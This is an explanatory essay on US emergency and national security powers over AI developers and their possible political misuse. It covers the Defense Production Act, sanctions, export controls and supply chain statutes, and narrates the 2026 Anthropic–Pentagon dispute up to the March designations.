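# Government emergency powers over AI developers and their potential use against political opponents

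## What emergency powers are and why AI developers are exposed to them

An emergency power is a legal power that lets the executive (a president or prime minister and their departments) act on companies or people in a crisis in ways that ordinary law forbids or slows. Governments use such powers to requisition goods, freeze bank accounts, close communications networks and send troops into cities. Since 2023 the United States has also applied such powers to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One of them, Anthropic, spent much of 2026 in court against the US government. It argued that officials had punished it for its views, and the government argued that it had protected military systems from an unreliable supplier.

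### Why governments have crisis powers

About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain rules for a state of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency: An Economic Analysis*. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Most of these constitutions let the executive censor the press and suspend certain basic rights, such as freedom of movement and assembly, during an emergency. The US Constitution is unusual in giving the president no express emergency powers, so presidents rely mainly on statutes Congress has already passed.

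The first argument for such statutes is speed. Elizabeth Goitein, a severe critic of how presidents use these powers, grants in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) that crises are unexpected, that existing law may not fit them, and that a legislature of two deliberating chambers cannot always act in time. Emergency law gives the president extra power until the crisis passes or Congress can legislate. The second argument is secrecy. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist 70* (1788) that a single person acts with more decision, secrecy and dispatch than a group, while a large legislature is better at deliberating and protecting the people's interests. The executive also controls the soldiers, intelligence agencies and purchasing departments, so it can move resources on the day it decides to.

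All of this would be just as useful to a ruler who wanted to hurt an opponent. An official who can act quickly and in secret can close a newspaper or bankrupt a firm before a judge has reviewed the reasons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Jackson wrote in that case that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers", and warned that emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) recounts that Chief Justice John Roberts echoed that warning in February 2026, when the court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law.

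The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) lists four elements of an emergency: it is sudden, it is grave, it calls for an immediate response, and somebody has to perceive it as an emergency. The last element matters because the person who decides that there is an emergency is very often the person who gains the powers. In 2017, 81 percent of constitutions with emergency clauses let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59 percent in 1950, and only 56 percent required anyone else to approve the declaration.

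*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 emergency declarations around the world and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to make unlawful declarations. *Autocratization by Decree* followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This may not mean that emergencies cause the erosion, since a leader who already intends to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency first. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that India's government under Narendra Modi has invoked formal emergency powers particularly in states governed by the opposition.

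*The Bound Executive* (2021) surveyed more than a hundred countries in the first months of the 2020 pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments did restrain national leaders. It suggests that the idea of an unchecked executive comes from national security crises and may not fit other kinds. This is only modest reassurance about AI, because governments have acted against AI developers on national security grounds.

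### Declared emergencies and standing security powers

A declared emergency is a formal finding by a head of government that activates powers listed in statutes. Officials can use a standing security power without a declaration once they find a threat to national security. Lawyers sometimes use "emergency" only for powers that require a declaration, but Goitein also includes laws such as the Insurrection Act, which lets a president deploy troops at home, because they confer extraordinary authority for extraordinary circumstances. The same reasoning applies to the security powers that matter for AI.

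In the United States, the *National Emergencies Act* of 1976 governs declared emergencies. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found that four emergency proclamations were still in force, the earliest from 1933, and that some 470 provisions of federal law gave the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency.

1. The president declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it.
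2. The declaration makes dormant powers available. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute where Goitein works, counts 137 of them, plus 13 that open only when Congress makes the declaration. The president must name the provisions he intends to use before using them.
3. The emergency ends on its first anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the ninety days before, and the same rule applies each year after that.
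4. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution. Each chamber must meet every six months to consider such a vote, and a fast-track procedure gives a committee fifteen calendar days to report the resolution and the full chamber three more to vote, unless the chamber decides otherwise.

Some of the 137 powers have their own conditions. Under *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to a threat that arises wholly or largely outside the United States. Diamond counts nearly a hundred other powers with no meaningful condition beyond an emergency declaration.

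The fourth step is weaker than Congress intended. The original Act allowed the two chambers to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and in 1985 Congress substituted the joint resolution, which the president can veto. In practice, ending an emergency against the president's will therefore takes two thirds of both chambers. The president can renew an emergency by publishing one notice a year, and the one President Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979 is still in effect (Little, 2025).

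The United States has hardly used these emergency powers on AI developers, and none of the following steps needed a declared emergency. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies training large models to share their safety test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs that covers peacetime as well as national emergencies. Critics cited in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) thought this a stretch for a statute about supplies of critical materials. President Trump has since revoked the order. In 2026, according to Anthropic's court complaint, the Trump administration threatened to use the same Act against the company and then designated the company a supply chain risk. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it lets agencies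 exclude the supplier from contracts.

The checks in the National Emergencies Act therefore do not apply. The Act exempts most of federal procurement law, including the section of title 41 used for one of the two designations of Anthropic. Such a designation does not have to be renewed each year, and Congress does not have to vote on it every six months. Any protection for the company must come from the statute that grants the power, the Constitution, or the courts.

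The two kinds of power can also be used together. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. Diamond describes how the administration used the declaration to gain access to a waiver in the Defense Production Act that removes limits on the president's authority to direct investment in domestic industry. The waiver requires only that the president has declared an emergency, so a court has very little to judge the decision against.

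### Why AI developers are unusual targets

Few companies develop frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which borrows its models from nuclear control, suggests that international rules could focus on the five to ten largest in the world. These companies depend on even fewer suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. The paper treats this concentration as an advantage for regulators. It does help honest regulators, but it also helps an official with a grudge, who has only a handful of firms to pressure, all with large, visible buildings and a constant need for new chips.

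A government could control an AI developer through chips and data centres, without taking over the company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government might run its own project to build AI as capable as people across most tasks, points out that a government could monopolise the necessary computing resources. Private companies would then be unable to train leading models, and the result would resemble nationalisation. According to the paper, a literal reading of the Defense Production Act appears to allow such a monopoly, though its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

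Developers also rent much of their computing from cloud companies that are large government contractors, so government pressure on those companies can reach the developers. A developer that loses government contracts may be hurt even more by the loss of other customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designations let the government forbid contractors, subcontractors and other vendors to use Anthropic's products. Many agencies can be involved. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that Anthropic's complaint named seventeen federal departments and agencies besides the Defense Department, including the Treasury, NASA and the Federal Reserve.

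AI developers are also exposed because of the nature of their product. The steel mills President Truman seized would have made the same steel under any owner, but a trained AI model is a set of computer files that a thief can copy and the developer can remotely retrain, restrict or withdraw from customers. This gives governments good reason to worry, and the federal appeals court that upheld one of the designations relied directly on this concern. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery, but the judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court said a defence system that depended on the model might "fail to engage".

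An AI developer is easy to coerce because an order to one company can cut off or change a service for every user at once, including users in other countries, without physical force. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, recommends that developers build access schemes in advance so that cyber security agencies and operators of vital infrastructure can keep or get priority access.

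Finally, AI is politically sensitive in a way that few industrial goods are. People use AI models to write speeches and look up political facts, agencies can use them to sift surveillance data, and armed forces can build them into weapons. Whoever sets a model's limits therefore has some influence over what citizens can say and what the state can do to them. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department concerned two such limits, on mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. The government sees this influence as the problem. After the appeals ruling, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, welcomed the prospect that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

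### Opponents and motives

The term "political opponent" includes opposition parties and their candidates, companies that criticise the government, the people who run those companies, and commercial rivals of the government's allies. Commercial rivals are easy to miss because officials may have no quarrel with them and may just want a friend's company to win the contract.

Presidents can also use emergency powers for political ends without targeting an opponent. Most American complaints concern presidents who used them to get around Congress on policy. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* accuses presidents of both parties of this, and cites President Biden's attempt to forgive student loans. Goitein's examples include President Trump's border wall and his tariffs. These cases show that the legal threshold for an emergency is low. They are weaker evidence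 that presidents use these powers to harm particular critics or firms, because showing that requires proof of motive.

Three legal terms describe the problem of motive. A pretext is a stated lawful reason that hides the real reason for an official act. Retaliation is official punishment of a person or company for legally protected speech. Deference is the weight a court gives to the executive's judgement, and it is greatest in national security cases. An official can have both a sincere security concern and a grudge. The more a court defers on the security concern, the harder it is to show that the official would not have acted without the grudge.

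In March 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, after talks failed over the Defense Department's demand to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in November that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models remain at legal risk unless the company wins.

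## The powers US law gives the government over an AI developer

The two designations of Anthropic relied on procurement statutes, and the earlier threat relied on the Defense Production Act. An administration could also use sanctions law, export controls, the emergency provisions of communications law or patent secrecy orders against an AI developer. These powers differ considerably in what an official must find before acting and what the company can do afterwards.

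### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Act in the first months of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the other four expire in 1953, including Title II, which let the government requisition property. The Act therefore no longer lets the government take a developer's data centres or model files outright, but it still lets the government direct how the company uses them.

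The president's power to compel companies comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act. The U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders* allows him to make a company accept a defence contract, if he finds it capable of doing the job, and perform it ahead of its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

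The president only has to make that judgement, and does not have to declare an emergency. The definition of national defence is also broad. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists what it covers, including military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. It is hard to think of a leading AI model with no connection to any of these.

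The Congressional Research Service also describes a scarcity test. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Under 50 U.S.C. 4511(b), this test applies only to orders that control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so it probably would not apply to an order telling one developer to supply the Defense Department.

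In practice the president delegates this power. Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and services, and it lets the Defense Department place "rated orders", contracts with a priority marking. The company gets no hearing before such an order arrives, and it has ten or fifteen working days, depending on the rating, to accept or reject it.

The grounds for rejecting an order matter a lot for AI. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier that treats its customers alike may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if the order is for an item it does not supply, but Commerce can override both grounds. *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a rule in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires recipients to accept every allocation order, with limited exceptions,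 and bars them from discriminating against these orders through higher prices or special terms.

A company that objects can ask Commerce for an exception and appeal a refusal, but it must normally comply in the meantime. It can also sue. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The government pays for what it orders, but it does not have to compensate the company for business lost by putting other customers second. The Act protects the company if those customers sue for late delivery. The customers are unlikely to get compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a steel buyer whose contract could not be fulfilled because the government had requisitioned the mill's output.

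Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend to companies, buy from them and subsidise them to expand defence production. In July 2025, the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would use Title III to buy $400 million of its preferred stock, although the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not explicitly authorise buying shares. Title III does not let the government compel a developer to do anything, but an administration could use it to finance a developer's rival.

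### Three orders under Title I

Suppose a developer sells its model to the Defense Department under terms that forbid mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department wants more than those terms allow. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) provides most of the legal analysis of this situation. Rozenshtein, a Minnesota law professor, wrote it the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic. Whether the department can use the Act to get what it wants depends on which of three things it demands.

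The department could demand that a developer serve the military first, with the same product other customers get. This is lawful on almost any reading. The priority power exists for this purpose, and Rozenshtein notes that the government uses it regularly, including for software and IT services. A developer could argue that it lacks the capacity to fill the order, or that the order has no real defence purpose, but a court would be slow to second-guess the president on whether it does. A large enough order could still hurt the company, because civilian customers would get slower service or none when computing capacity is short.

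**Drop the usage terms.** Here the department wants the existing model without the contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this changes only the contract, since the product keeps the same capabilities and weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves). The allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions.

The developer would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version, so the government is demanding a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has written that the Act ought to state clearly if Congress meant to make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily supply. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, read the Act more broadly. Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine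 would help the company. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of vast economic or political importance. The government could reply that the Act is openly a statute for directing the economy, so Congress did authorise some compulsion.

The regulations do not settle the matter. A usage policy that applies to every customer looks like a "regularly established" term of sale, and a supplier may refuse a buyer who rejects such terms unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably gives the government the stronger case, and quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk". The outcome might depend heavily on the developer's other contracts. If it had already sold the model without the restrictions, it could hardly claim that no such product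 existed.

**Retraining the model.** The department now wants the company to remove safeguards it trained into the model, so that the model stops refusing certain requests. The government's one good textual argument is that the Act's definition of services covers the development of a critical technology item. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does, and the regulations by default let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not make.

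The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Defense Production Act expressly gives the government power to compel companies, so the government would have a stronger case against an AI developer than it had against Apple.

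A developer could also challenge an order to remove the safeguards on free speech grounds. If its training choices resemble an editor's, the order would force it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends, and nobody knows whether it covers training a model. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, call the threat to compel a redesign probably the most expansive act of AI regulation the US government has ever attempted.

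A more practical obstacle is that Title I's priority power excludes contracts of employment. The government can order a company to retrain a model, but it cannot use this power to compel the engineers who would do the work, and they could resign.

The government would very likely win on priority, would be somewhat more likely than not to win on usage terms, and would probably lose on retraining, though the last two are guesses about largely untested law. Because of the criminal penalties, a company that received any of these orders would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it can sometimes get within days. An official may never need to issue the order. Baker observed that a potential authority is sometimes enough leverage by itself, and the legal uncertainty adds to that leverage because a company can't be confident that it would win.

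### Reporting duties and Executive Order 14110

Title VII lets the president demand information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. He may also have premises inspected and sworn testimony taken. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and check that the government does not already hold adequate data. Most of what they collect is confidential under the Act. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, which would be trivial to a leading developer, but an individual who refuses can also be imprisoned for up to a year.

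President Biden used this power in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. Companies developing the most capable general-purpose models had to report to the government on their training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which staff or outside experts try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

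The critics who thought this stretched a supply statute had a point about the order's purpose. In 2023 the government wanted to know whether AI models were dangerous. It was not short of models or trying to buy any. Checking whether products are dangerous is the job of a safety regulator, and Congress had never created one for AI. On this view, the order used a procurement law to set up a permanent regulatory scheme.

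The administration's defenders could point out that the information power covers any person, lets the president decide whether the information is needed, and expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department has used it to survey many other industries. A government that expects to depend on AI for its defence has an obvious interest in knowing who is building it and how secure the model weights are. The case for demanding test results is weaker, except where the tests concern weapons or cyber attacks.

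No court ruled on the dispute before the order ended. The order still matters as a precedent, and Rozenshtein explains that it works both for and against a developer. After 2023, a company would find it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI. But a duty to answer questions is much less demanding than a duty to supply a product, and Republicans who called even the reporting duty "overreach" would have more reason to object to Title I orders.

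### The renewal of September 2026

Congress has never made the main powers of the Defense Production Act permanent. In December 2025, it moved their expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to 11 December 2026 and made no other change. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*.

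The Act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but was due to expire within days. Congress had many other deadlines on the same date, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), published at the end of October, said another round of temporary extensions was possible. Congress has extended the Act at least 53 times since 1950 but has let it lapse at least twice in the past forty years, for about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

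If the Act lapsed, a developer would be only partly protected. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts already awarded.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the DPA to September 2031 and restrict the priority power in Title I. The president can now use that power without a declaration. Under the bill, he could use it only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The change is worth having, but it is smaller than it looks, because dozens of declared national emergencies are already in force and the president can declare another at any time. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August, when the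 Congressional Research Service reviewed it.

### Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the legal basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. The president can then freeze property and forbid transactions, and the Treasury Department usually decides which people and companies to sanction.

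The power covers only property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest. Courts have interpreted "interest" broadly, which weakens the protection this limit gives American developers. After the September 2001 attacks, Treasury froze the assets of several charities based in the United States. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that a foreigner's beneficial interest could be enough even though an American corporation legally owned the property. Large AI developers have foreign investors and foreign customers, and some rent data centres abroad. Freezing all of such a company's assets would still be an extraordinary step, since the president would have to connect the freeze to a foreign threat. He could much more easily block a particular foreign investment or forbid the company to serve users in a particular country.

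The president also may not use the Act to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exemption.

Courts have not settled whether the exemption covers AI. A developer would argue that a model's answers are text and images, like the contents of a magazine. The government would reply that Treasury's sanctions rules generally exclude from the exemption material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks. It could also argue that the model itself resembles a machine more than a publication, since people value it for what it can do. The developer's argument seems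 stronger for the answers than for the model's weights.

Treasury can freeze the company's assets without warning and while it is still investigating, but it must give some explanation afterwards. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the department had violated an American charity's rights by failing to give it proper notice of the reasons and by freezing its assets without a warrant. Judges otherwise defer heavily to the executive in sanctions cases and can consider classified evidence that the company never sees. They have generally refused to treat a freeze as a taking of property, so the company is unlikely to be compensated.

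Executive Order 14110 also used this Act, but for a narrower purpose. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large AI models.

### Export controls

An export control forbids giving listed goods, software or technology to foreign persons without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government a standing power to impose these controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides what to list and who gets a licence, in consultation with other departments.

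Under US law, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national at its office in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Leading AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a strict control on a model could limit which of a company's own employees can have access to it.

In January 2025 the bureau wrote a rule controlling the export of unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the rule showed that the 2018 Act could apply directly to a trained model. The Act is harder to apply to use over the internet, because the bureau has said in a series of advisory opinions since 2009 that letting a customer run software remotely does not by itself export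 the software. A control on weights would therefore not automatically stop a foreigner from using a chatbot, and the bureau would need another legal theory or another rule to do so.

The bureau's rules also let it regulate one company at a time by sending an "is informed" letter. The letter notifies the company that it now needs a licence for a particular product, destination or customer because of an unacceptable risk, such as use by a foreign military. The bureau need not publish the letter or invite comments, and competitors who don't receive one can carry on as before. Nvidia, the chip designer, disclosed in August 2022 that it had received a letter covering its most advanced AI chips. Such letters have a legitimate purpose, since a public rule takes months and a buyer who reads a draft can stock up before it takes effect. But they would also suit an official with a political motive,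 because they are quick and private and affect only the company he chooses.

Courts have little power to review the bureau's decisions. A company can usually challenge a federal agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Congress exempted actions under the 2018 Act from this review, and from the duty to consult the public on new rules. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, for instance that the letter punished it for its speech, or argue that the bureau plainly exceeded its statutory power. The federal appeals court in Washington allowed for the second argument in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), but it required a clear and obvious violation, which the Chinese textile company that sued failed to show.

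The 2018 Act does not let the bureau control items covered by the speech exemption in the sanctions law, apart from certain controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. A developer could therefore repeat its argument that a model's output is information. The developer can apply for a licence, but the bureau owes it no compensation for refusing one.

### The two supply chain statutes

The designations of Anthropic rest on two statutes. Congress enacted the first version of what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 for the Defense Department in 2011. It added 41 U.S.C. 4713 for the whole executive branch in December 2018, when it was mainly worried about Russian and Chinese technology. The statutes resemble each other but define supply chain risk differently.

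| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What is at risk | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | Information technology that agencies buy, including software and cloud services |
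| Resulting harm | Spying on the system, or denying, disrupting or degrading its use | Spying, denial, disruption or manipulation of the product or the data in it |
| Who decides | The secretary of defense or the head of a military department | The head of any executive agency |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and thirty days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases |
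| Court | A district court, under general administrative law | The federal appeals court in Washington, within sixty days |

The 2018 definition in section 4713 is much wider than the one in section 3252 because it covers manipulation by "any person", which could include the supplier itself. Section 3252 requires the government to link the risk to an adversary, a word that the statute does not define and that the two sides dispute in court. The wider definition fits AI well because the developer is usually the party best able to change how a model behaves.

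Under both statutes, the agency's senior purchasing and technology officials must jointly recommend the exclusion based on a risk assessment. The decision-maker must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress must receive notice. If the agency skips any of these steps, the company has an argument it can win without proving anyone's motive.

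Section 4713 formally gives suppliers more protection than section 3252. The agency must tell the company that it is considering an exclusion, disclose the reasons as far as security allows, and consider the company's reply. But if the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the company first and take these steps afterwards. The agency head must also review each exclusion every year. Section 3252 requires neither notice nor an annual review. It also lets the secretary restrict disclosure of the reasons, and if he does, the statute bars bid protests, the usual way for contractors to challenge a purchasing decision.

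The two statutes also limit what an exclusion can cover. The defence statute lets the department direct a contractor to exclude the supplier from work on a national security system. It gives no express power to impose a secondary boycott, an order that third parties stop dealing with the targeted company if they want government business. The statute covers a weapons manufacturer that uses a banned model to help design a missile guidance system, but it is very hard to apply to the same manufacturer's use of the model to schedule staff holidays. Section 4713 likewise concerns what agencies procure. Neither statute compensates the supplier. If an agency cancels an existing contract, the company can usually recover some of its costs under the contract's termination clause, but it recovers nothing for the customers who leave because of the label.

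### Communications networks and secret inventions

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities. For radio stations, the president must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942, and it requires a proclamation of a state or threat of war. In each case the president must also judge the step necessary for national security or defence. There is no prior hearing. The government must pay just compensation if it uses or controls a facility, and an owner who rejects the president's figure can take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest of what is owed.

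No president has used section 706 to close part of the internet, so nobody knows exactly how it would apply to an AI developer. The Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services incidental to transmission. That probably covers the cables and switches that connect a data centre to its users. It is less clear that it covers the computers that run the model, since they do far more than transmit messages. The distinction might not matter much to the company, because closing the connections alone would stop users from reaching the model. An order broad enough to cut off one developer's data centre could also cut off the cloud company that owns it and the other tenants in the building, so section 706 is poorly suited to targeting a single critic. The president would also have to proclaim at least a threat of war before using it.

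Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can show patent applications to the Defense Department and other security agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The office notifies the inventor, who can appeal the order to the secretary of commerce. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it each year without limit. In a declared national emergency, it stays in effect until six months after the emergency ends.

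An inventor who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. The Act lets the inventor claim compensation for the damage the secrecy causes and for any use the government makes of the invention, and sue if the agency's offer is too low. But the inventor has to prove the loss for an invention that has never been on the market.

A secrecy order could stop a developer from publishing or selling a new training method, and the public might never hear of the order. But the government can issue one only after the developer files a patent application. Developers keep most of their important methods as trade secrets, and they do not need a patent to train a model or sell access to it.

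## What the US government did to AI developers in 2026

In 2026, the government used or threatened to use three of these powers against AI developers. The Defense Department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and then designated the company a supply chain risk. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them off the market for nineteen days. While those controls were in force, OpenAI held back the general release of a new model at the government's request, without a formal order.

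### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon dispute comes from the court case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed some uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

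The department seemed satisfied with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

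Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would be a weak safeguard. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

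Other companies faced the same demand as Anthropic. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The subsection announcing this included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the same subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

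### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that the models were unsafe or insecure.

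He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. The department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

These threats are hard to reconcile as security judgements, because a designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to have in military systems, while an order under the Act would imply that the military cannot do without it. They make more sense as bargaining, since either one would end the company's say over how the military used its product.

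Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments such as Defense would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it had tried to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

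A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The defence statute gives no express power to impose such a secondary boycott.

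Agencies began complying within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the agency that oversees housing finance took similar steps in the following days.

### The designations and the removal order

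The formal justification came after the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March. On 3 March, Hegseth signed a determination under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the statute on national security systems, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. That month, the department also designated the company under 41 U.S.C. 4713, the broader statute on information technology purchases.

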